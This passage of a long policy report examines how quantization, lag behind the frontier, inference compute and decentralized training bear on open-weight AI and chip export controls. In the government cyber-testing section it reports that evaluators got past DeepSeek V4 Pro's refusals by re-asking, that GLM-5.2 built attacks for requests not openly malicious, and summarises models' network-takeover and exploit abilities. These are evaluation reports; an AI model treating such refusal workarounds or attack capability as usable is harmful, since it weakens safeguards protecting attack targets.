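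This is probably because a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight, so a rounding error of the same size destroys more. Past some point, further training makes the quantized model worse, because the extra loss from rounding exceeds the gain from training. The rule of thumb for using a training budget efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,000. Developers overtrain small models because they are cheap to run, and the formula predicts that these models lose the most when users quantize them.

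The experiments used networks much smaller than today's large models. Most had between 30 and 220 million parameters, and the largest had 1.7 billion. The formula also describes only rounding after training, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash at the precision their developers released.

Later work is consistent with the finding but does not confirm it. The formula would predict the good 1-bit results for very large models if those models saw fewer tokens per parameter, but DeepSeek also trained its model for 4 bits, which could explain the tolerance just as well. Kim's results show that the loss depends heavily on the method, since two files with 3 bits per weight gave 63 per cent and 107 per cent of the original's successes. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) derives related laws mathematically, but for low precision during training and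 in a much simpler kind of model. In that model, one type of rounding acts like a reduction in data and leaves the model's effective size unchanged, whereas Kumar and colleagues describe low-precision training as shrinking the effective number of parameters. None of these studies tested the finding directly by training one large model on several amounts of text and rounding each version.

### Refusals and other behaviour

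A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from its weights, so rounding could weaken it, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. The tests above don't show which, because they measured ability and did not score refusals. They do show that behaviour can change while accuracy stays about the same. In the experiments by Mehboob and colleagues, the model Devstral crashed less often after rounding but gave more wrong answers, which users may miss more easily than crashes.

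The closest evidence on reliability concerns models that match images with text. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues tested more than 8,000 compressed versions of these models. At 8 bits, the model's confidence matched its accuracy better in about 40 per cent of runs. That is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of what a chatbot will refuse to do at 2 bits.

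A developer's safety tests therefore apply to the precision it tested, and a heavily quantized copy needs its own tests. This matters most for people who want a safe model. Someone who wants a harmful one doesn't need quantization to remove the safeguards, because retraining a downloaded model does so cheaply.

### How many bits keep it the same model

If the developer released the model in 4 bits, a user who runs the official file has the same model that the developer tested. The weights take up 63 GB for gpt-oss-120B, 156 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 1.56 TB for Kimi K3, and running the model requires additional working memory.

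For a model released at 8 or 16 bits, 4 bits is usually enough for conversation, answering questions and short programming jobs. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the typical loss for dense models at one to three points on the Artificial Analysis index. Nvidia's version of Qwen shows that 4 bits can also be enough for long agent work, but the GLM-5.2 trial is a good reason to use 8 bits until somebody has run long tests on the particular file. Below 4 bits, only Kim's files kept up with the original on DeepSWE. The other files at 3 bits or less lost more than a quarter of the tasks.

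These minimums raise the price of local use. GLM-5.2 takes about 420 GB in NVFP4, which fits on a 512 GB Mac, and 744 GB at 8 bits, which needs two. Four 256 GB Macs could barely hold Muse Spark Open's 816 GB of weights at 8 bits, and they would have to read 42 GB per token instead of 25. Apple published speeds for the 4-bit version but no test scores, so users don't know how much of the original model's ability it keeps.

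On a 128 GB machine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fits only at about 3 bits (103 GB) or less. In May 2026 the full-precision model scored one index point higher than Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on the same machine without quantization. If compressing DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 2 bits lowers its score by more than that point, Qwen3.6-27B is the better model to run.

Compression also affects some uses more than others. A heavily quantized model can still give an explanation or write a short program, while an agent that has to work unsupervised for an hour fails first as precision drops. Low precision is therefore weak protection against someone who only needs answers.

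Claims about the largest models need the most care. Alibaba's open Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and takes 4.9 TB at its original 16 bits, or 2.6 TB at 8 bits. A single Mac with 512 GB of memory can hold only the 397 GB version, which uses a 1.19-bit format. On another large model, the top-ranked token in that format matched the original's 66 per cent of the time. Unsloth was still testing the format when it published the 397 GB version.

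## How far local models trail the frontier

Home users trail the frontier for two reasons. The strongest models are closed, meaning their developers don't release the weights, so home users have to wait for someone to publish a comparable model. That model may be too large for their machines, in which case they have to wait again for a smaller one. The "open-weight lag" is the time by which the best downloadable model of any size trails the best closed model. The "home lag" is the same measure for the best model that fits a particular machine. It can't be shorter than the open-weight lag and is usually much longer.

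### The best open models of any size

Most estimates use one simple method. An open model comes out on date D and scores S on some test. The analyst looks back for T, the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored S or more:

Lag = D − T

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

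An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, would have been about 195 days behind by early November if no stronger open model had appeared.

A figure for one model is also noisy. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, but Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below GPT-5, from August 2025, and the top is above GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. Averages over several models are steadier. In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it found that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5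 and GPT-5.5.

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the lag on the main Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) got the date in its title by extending a similar trend line to zero. It then repeated the analysis on 18 separate tests and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's count stood at 93 days on 3 December 2026.

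*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) explains the swings as cycles in which a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other companies work it out and the gap closes. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current period of AI agents. It concludes that the catch-up time halves with each period. But it counts only three periods, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, another closed model from the start of the agent period.

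The lag can also be measured by the length of the tasks that models can do. The research group METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model handles tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's trend line is a reason to distrust such forecasts.

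### The best model for one graphics card or laptop

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single top consumer graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. Epoch AI used four measures: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On each measure in its data, the best small model was either EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, or a Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters. The first closed model to do as well was o1 or o3-mini, released six to eight months earlier.

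The card has 32 GB of memory, so its owner has to run a compressed copy of a 32-billion-parameter model. Any ability the model loses in compression puts home users further behind the frontier.

Epoch AI's newer data suggest that the home lag has not shrunk since. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, which is small enough for the same card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026. An April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3, so the home lag was at least ten months, while the open-weight lag averaged four.

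*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout the period. For each date the article picks the strongest open model that fits and writes at least 5 tokens a second:

| Date | Model | Format on the laptop | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 4-bit | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 4-bit | 16 |
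| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4-bit | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 4-bit, as released | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | mostly 2-bit | 47 |

Artificial Analysis tests full-precision copies, so only the gpt-oss-120B score applies to the file that the laptop runs. The last row is the least certain because its file is the most heavily compressed.

The March 2025 row also looks wrong. The score falls from 16 to 14, which can't happen if each row shows the strongest model available, since people could still run Qwen 2.5. Alibaba had also released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, at the start of that month. On an older version of the index, it scored 48, against 26 for Qwen2.5 32B and 49 for OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20B. Much of the improvement had probably reached laptops through reasoning training five months before August 2025, when the article dates the first big jump, which it attributes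 to MoE designs.

The series shows how quickly the models that fit on one laptop improved, but it doesn't compare them with the frontier. Epoch AI's data allow that comparison for gpt-oss-120B. It scored 140.8 on the ECI in August 2025, and o3-mini had scored 141.6 that January, so the laptop model was at least six months behind the frontier.

Raschka's autumn figures are for much larger models, such as Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at exactly 4 bits each, they take up about 550 GB, slightly too much for the largest Mac's memory.

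### Why the true lag is longer

Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, by accident or on purpose, or on exercises that closely resemble its tasks. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned this way, so their lag in real use may be longer than their scores suggest. Many public tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models from the rest.

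In DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model is level with closed models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

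p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model that solves hard tasks gets a high θ, and a task that only strong models solve gets a high δ. CAISI converted the abilities (θ) to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

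The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Some of that gap may come from CAISI's cap on the tokens each model could use, which would put a model that needs more attempts at a disadvantage.

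CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 came within a few points of the best American models in mathematics but scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 80 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI tested it at 8 bits, but a single 512 GB Mac can hold it only at about 4 bits. Someone running it on that Mac in December 2026 therefore has, at best, a model that matches what OpenAI was selling a year earlier.

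Closed developers also finish training models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, a model related to Claude Fable, in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind Fable 5's release, so it would be about 290 days behind the end of Mythos's training. Open developers also delay releasing finished models. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service in October and published the weights in November. The true lag is therefore longer than the lag between releases only by the difference between the two delays, which nobody outside the companies can measure precisely.

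People who use the models also tend to put the lag at the long end of the estimates. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six months. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

### Government tests of cyber ability

Governments worry most about abilities that could help an attacker, and their published measurements mostly concern hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on individual cyber skills and on simulated attacks against whole networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the best open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

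AISI's simulated company network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. On tests of individual skills, it matched models only four months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and AISI can't tell from it whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or lack of long-term planning. Still, the longer lag on long tasks fits the PortBench results, and compression hurts long tasks most, so a home user's compressed copy would probably fall further behind.

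How far two open models trailed the closed frontier when they came out, in months:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 | 6 |
| AISI, separate cyber skills | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 | almost 7 |

Closed models jumped ahead in spring 2026, and in July AISI did not know whether open models would follow. The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and was built with a way in, so these results apply to small, poorly protected systems.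 In the assessment's 41 tasks on turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag on an Epoch AI index made only of cyber tests, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports a similar lag of about seven months on a test of a quite different skill, reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

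By December open models had caught up with part of the spring jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three new and better-defended networks. Moonshot released the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released its model in June. AISI judged that the lag had broadly held while the capability of models anyone can download had risen. Neither model completed the hardest network.

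Safeguards did little to slow these tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build an attack when the request wasn't openly malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

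### The lag as warning time

AISI, like Pilz, Heim and Brown, treats the lag as time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability spreads. Measurements from 2026 put the lag at four to seven months for cyber ability. For models that fit on one consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's data suggest a lag of ten months or more in general ability, but nobody has shown that the same holds for hacking. A government that tests closed models before release also gains however long the developer delays the release.

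Mandatory testing and other controls at the frontier therefore give defenders notice of what home users will later be able to do, but don't prevent it. Their value depends on how defenders use the time. Software companies can repair flaws within months, but they also have to get the repairs to users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before the corrected versions reached users. New medicines and vaccines usually take years, and Pilz, Heim and Brown already doubted that a head start would be enough in biology.

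Chip controls could lengthen the warning by slowing the companies that publish weights, and Raschka's figures suggest by how much. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trailed the frontier by 177 days, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed it by 93. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the lag on that index would have been about six months instead of three, and perhaps longer if Amazon learned from Chinese models and papers. Amazon faces no export controls on its chips, so its longer lag must have other causes, including what the company chooses to build and release openly.

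The warning also depends on governments watching closed models instead of waiting for each open one. CAISI published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already shown stronger cyber abilities than Kimi K3.

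## Whether one copy matters or many

The owner of a model a few months behind the frontier still has to run it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that holding the weights could become less valuable because reasoning models improve when they run longer. Downloading or stealing a model avoids the cost of training it, but not the cost of computing each answer. If each answer takes a hundred times as much computing as before, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

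### When the weights matter less

Ord's argument holds only if the extra computing goes into deployment, meaning the work a finished model does for its users. A company can instead use it inside the laboratory, by having a model reason at length about many problems and then training a new model to give the same answers straight away. Anyone who downloads the new model's weights then gets the improvement without having to repeat that computing.

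AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google DeepMind, learned by repeating that cycle over 29 million games against itself. Without search during play, the finished network had a rating of 3,055, which is professional level. Search, which takes extra computing for each move, raised the rating to 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players.

Developers of language models use computing power in both places. The October revision of Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) cites reports that xAI used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the first stage of training, and that OpenAI trained o3 on the output of its predecessor, o1. His condition therefore holds only in part. He now claims only that the shift would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open-weight models, a qualification he did not make in February.

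The original essay gives a rule of thumb for the value of longer reasoning:

Effective training computing = actual training computing × (increase in inference computing)^0.7

By this rule, reasoning for 100 times as long is worth about 25 times as much training. On the four Mac Studios that run Muse Spark Open at 36 tokens a second, a question that normally takes 10,000 tokens would then take a million, or nearly eight hours. Reasoning for 10,000 times as long would take a month per question, and Ord notes that current methods often stop improving before that point. The owner of one copy could wait this long for answers to a few questions but not to thousands.

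Ord also compares what a model costs to train with what it costs to use. Leaving post-training aside:

Total computing ≈ N × D + d × N × I

Deployment uses more compute than training once a model has generated more tokens than it was trained on. A rough estimate for a model like GPT-4 is a trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, so deployment overtakes training after ten trillion generated tokens. Popular commercial models apparently pass that point, while four Mac Studios would need about 8,800 years to reach it. Free weights therefore save a private user nearly all the compute a model requires, but they save a company with hundreds of millions of users less than half.

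Ord's revision adds an exception for this reason. Someone who wants very good performance on a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't need to run the model at scale. Longer reasoning lets more of the available models reach the required level, so this risk could grow even as open weights lose commercial value.

Inference is much easier than training to spread over many sites, so more companies can supply it. Ord therefore expects the shift towards inference to make export controls, datacentre monitoring and checks on cloud customers less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

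### A day's work for four Mac Studios

At 36 tokens a second, the cluster generates about 3.1 million tokens a day. Running several conversations at once would raise the total somewhat, because the machines could use some of the weights they load for more than one token. The gain is limited in an MoE model, where different conversations often need different experts.

The speed is respectable for a single user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports spot checks of hosted services at about 35 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, 30 to 35 for GPT-5.5 and 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7.

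An agent's session takes far more computing than a single answer. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions of up to 200 turns. The average request contains about 27,000 tokens, mostly earlier work and the output of tools. Epoch AI assumes one token written for every 25 read, so a 200-turn session would produce about 216,000 tokens. The Macs would take 100 minutes to write these, and they would also have to read 5.4 million tokens of requests. If the software reuses saved results for 80 per cent of that text, as Epoch AI assumes in its pricing, the reading adds at least 13 minutes at the peak speed of one M5 Ultra. The cluster could finish about a dozen such sessions a day.

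The cluster could provide a useful assistant for a few people. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per person per day. The cluster could support three people at that rate. Some of Apple's software engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Either amount is more than the cluster can generate in a day.

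### The same work in a datacentre

Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack, which links 72 Nvidia chips, can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input. Matching that would take about 11,000 clusters of four Macs.

Most of the difference comes from sharing memory reads among users. The rack reads all 500 GB of Kimi K2.6's weights in about 0.9 milliseconds, and each reading can serve hundreds of users at once, while a reading on a home computer with one user serves only that person. In Epoch AI's calculation, adding users to the rack raises total output until there are about 870 of them, when arithmetic becomes the limit.

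The 400,000 figure is partly a projection. Epoch AI first calculated 640,000, then lowered the figure after comparing its predictions with 111 real test runs, the largest of which used systems much smaller than a full rack. The advantage also shrinks with long prompts. Epoch AI's figures for all such chips fall by 70 per cent when requests grow to 25,000 tokens, and by more than 97 per cent at 128,000.

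The datacentre has an even clearer advantage in energy use. At their 1.2-kilowatt peak, four Macs use 33 joules per token (1,200 watts ÷ 36 tokens a second). Nvidia reports that its GB300 chips can support 61,400 coding agents per megawatt at a target speed of 30 tokens a second, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model than Muse Spark Open. That is 16 watts per agent, or about half a joule per token if the agent writes without pausing. If the Macs run one agent, they use about 70 times as much power. The datacentre figure covers only the chips and their memory, because Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, excludes cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Doubling the figure to cover them would still leave a gap of more than thirtyfold.

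Local and hosted models are closer in cost. If the $38,000 Mac cluster ran around the clock for three years, the hardware would cost $11 per million tokens, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $1.40. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, but people running agents also pay for input tokens. With input included, Epoch AI's assumptions about Apple's $300 budgets imply about $12 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, almost the same as the Macs, and $60 for Claude Opus 4.7. Few people keep a machine busy all night, though. At eight hours a day, the Macs would cost about $35 per million tokens, three times the hosted price of Kimi K2.6.

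A local user pays a modest premium for privacy and freedom from a provider's rules. Someone who wants to run a thousand agents locally has to buy a thousand clusters for $38 million, while a datacentre could run them on about 18 GB300 chips, based on Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip.

### How large the total is

Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Matching the top of that range would take more than 550 million of the Mac clusters, or over two billion machines.

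According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' arithmetic capacity rose 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure uses an index from Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. A Mac cluster bought in mid-2025 therefore had less than a quarter of its original share of the world's capacity to run agents a year later.

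Counting operations can therefore understate how much the controls withhold. Nvidia reports that an H200 supports 1.4 agents in the same test, against 57.5 for a GB300. At that rate, the 890,000 H200s that IAPS thought the January 2026 rule would let Chinese customers buy could run about 1.2 million agents. About 300 racks of GB300s could run as many. The comparison favors the newer chip, because Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and expects that its performance can be improved. A fivefold improvement would still leave the H200 at 7 agents, about an eighth of the GB300's figure.

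The value of all these copies depends on demand. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as it then expected capacity to grow. This growth suggests that extra copies are still valuable, although some of those tokens come from small, cheap models.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, are less sure that demand will keep up. They estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or tens to hundreds of millions with the best closed models. The closed-model agents alone would supply the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, while the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye warn that this could create a glut, in which case a country with a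 seventh of America's chips would be at less of a disadvantage than that ratio implies.

### Idle laptops and desktops

*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues in Stanford's Hazy Research group, provides the best evidence against treating datacentres as the whole supply of compute. It estimates that idle American PCs could add 30 to 40 per cent to the country's inference capacity. The paper assumes 70 million PCs with AI hardware, each performing about 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 14 million datacentre chips performing 2,000 trillion each. The PCs would then perform 10.5 billion trillion operations a second in total, or 37 per cent of the datacentres' 28 billion trillion.

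The datacentre figure looks about right. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the computing delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. That would put about 16 million H100-equivalents there.

However, the estimate concerns easy work. Dunnmon and colleagues consider single questions and models with at most 20 billion parameters, which answered 88.7 per cent of the questions in their study correctly. Datacentre chips run such models at least 1.4 times as efficiently as local chips, a much smaller gap than for large models and long agent sessions. The estimate also covers only arithmetic, but a strong model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory to run at all, and very few PCs have that much.

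Dunnmon and colleagues also claim that using PCs in this way would let the United States answer two to four times as many questions. Most of that gain comes from the small model, which needs about a sixth as many operations as the large one they compare it with. By their figures, datacentres could answer almost four times as many questions without any PCs by sending the easy ones to a small model.

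Dunnmon and colleagues present idle PCs as an American advantage and want to keep the export controls. But PCs would add proportionally more to a country that has few datacentre chips. If China had 14 million comparable PCs, a fifth of the American number, they would provide as much raw arithmetic as a million H100s, which is about half of China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's figures. That would weaken the case that controls limit how many people a country can serve with chatbots and answers to simple questions, but it would help little with running agents.

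### Which uses need many copies

The amount of output a job needs varies enormously. These are rough writing times on the four Macs, with the exploit priced as if its tokens cost the same as Kimi K2.6's:

| Job | Output tokens | Time on four Mac Studios |
|---|---|---|
| One hard question | 10,000 | 5 minutes |
| One 200-turn coding session | 216,000 | 100 minutes |
| 10,000 scam messages of 300 tokens | 3 million | 1 day |
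| One working browser exploit, at $1,000 | 83 million | 4 weeks |
| One day's AI use by Meta's employees | 85 billion | 75 years |

Limiting the number of copies doesn't prevent a single misuse that requires only information or a short piece of work. One copy is enough for that, and limits on datacentre chips don't stop its owner. Even a scam that sends thousands of personal messages can run on one cluster.

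The browser exploit, modelled on GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks, is an exception, because such attacks work only until users install the fix. An attacker who needed four weeks on local machines might finish after most users had updated. Renting datacentre capacity would avoid the delay, but the provider might notice. Limited computing power therefore gives defenders some protection against such attacks, even when the attacker already has the weights.

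The hardware needed for **a firm's workforce of agents** depends on the size of the firm. Ten people who use AI as heavily as Meta's employees could manage with three or four clusters. All of Meta would need about 27,000 clusters, costing a billion dollars. About eight datacentre racks could carry the same average load at the prompt lengths typical of coding agents, though busy hours would require more. A large company therefore depends on datacentre chips, owned or rented, and a country short of them can run fewer companies of this kind. Heim's argument about virtual employees holds here, as long as the work needs strong models.

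The number of copies matters most clearly for automated AI research. According to Epoch AI, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, so researchers are finding uses for more copies as fast as they get them. Research also uses inference to make training data. A rack could write ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, Ord's figure for the size of GPT-4's training data, in under ten months. AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games before each update to its network, and a language model that improved the same way would need enormous amounts of output for each update. Researchers also need chips for their experiments.

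**Military use** requires datacentres for some tasks but not others. An army that wants AI to read every intercepted message or examine every satellite image needs a datacentre's throughput, so limits on chips restrict how much it can process. A vehicle that has lost its radio link needs only one small copy on board. Dunnmon and colleagues count working without a reliable connection among the main advantages of local models. An army could put such copies in ten thousand vehicles without buying any datacentre accelerators, because each vehicle would carry its own computer. None of the estimates above covers military demand, so the share that would need datacentres is unclear.

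## Whether strong models can be trained without datacentre chips

Every local copy of a model comes from a training run that someone else carried out. If ordinary computers could also train strong models, chip controls would constrain states and companies much less, and private users would no longer depend on publishers such as Moonshot. Whether ordinary computers can do this depends on how much computation training takes and how well the work can be divided among machines.

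### Why training is hard to spread out

Inference is easy to split across computers because different users' questions can run on machines that never communicate. In training, every machine changes the same set of weights, so the machines have to keep exchanging their changes.

For each token, the forward pass, which is all that inference needs, takes about two operations per weight. The backward pass finds the gradient, a number for each weight that gives the direction and size of its correction, and takes about four. The total is:

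Training operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of training tokens. A dense model with 100 billion weights, trained on the usual 20 tokens per weight, needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training also takes far more memory than inference. The program normally stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages of earlier gradients, often 16 bytes in all. A 4-bit copy for inference takes little more than half a byte per weight. At 16 bytes each, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights would fill 13 TB, the memory of 26 of the largest Macs. The program must also store results from the forward pass that the backward pass needs.

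Software can relax the memory limit. The *‘AI hardware’ directory* on gwern.net lists *MegaTrain*, a 2026 paper on training models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. But the computation still has to be done, and an H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak would need about 127 years to train the 100-billion-weight model above.

When many machines train a model together, each usually trains its own copy on different text, and they average their gradients before each step. Datacentre chips do this over links that carry 400 gigabits a second or more, while a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one exchange of gradients over such a connection would take eight days for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The training run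 needs about 235,000 exchanges, which alone would take some 5,000 years.

### A hundred thousand machine-years

A desktop computer capable of 100 trillion operations a second would take about 105,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations if it sustained 30 per cent of that speed, the share Sastry and colleagues assumed for datacentre chips. A hundred thousand such machines would need just over a year, even if they lost no time exchanging gradients.

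Nvidia rates the DGX Spark at a peak of 100 trillion operations a second, and Apple's claims imply a slightly higher peak for the M5 Ultra. The closest measure of actual training speed is prompt reading, which is the same calculation as the forward pass. In the benchmark that Pinggy cites, an M3 Ultra read 214 tokens a second with GLM-5.2, which uses roughly 40 billion weights per token. That is 17 trillion operations a second, or about 185,000 machine-years for the run. Apple found the M5 Ultra up to 4.6 times as fast at reading prompts, which would cut the total to about 40,000 machine-years. Real training would be slower than prompt reading because it also needs a backward pass and more memory traffic.

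An ordinary CPU with a peak of a trillion operations a second, running at the same 30 per cent of peak, would need more than ten million years.

Smaller training runs come closer to what a group of desktops could do. The table uses the assumed speed of 30 trillion operations a second. Most of the model figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which combines developers' reports with Epoch AI's estimates. Teams trained INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B over the internet, and companies trained the others in datacentres.

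| Model | Training operations | Share of Grok 4's | Desktop machine-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% | 63 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% | 510 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% | 3,500 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 22,000 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 13% | 70,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 530,000 |

Of the models in the table, DeepSeek-V3 should worry defenders of the controls most. A thousand desktops could do the arithmetic needed to train it in three and a half years, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a model of that quality. But DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and is well behind the models people can now download for free.

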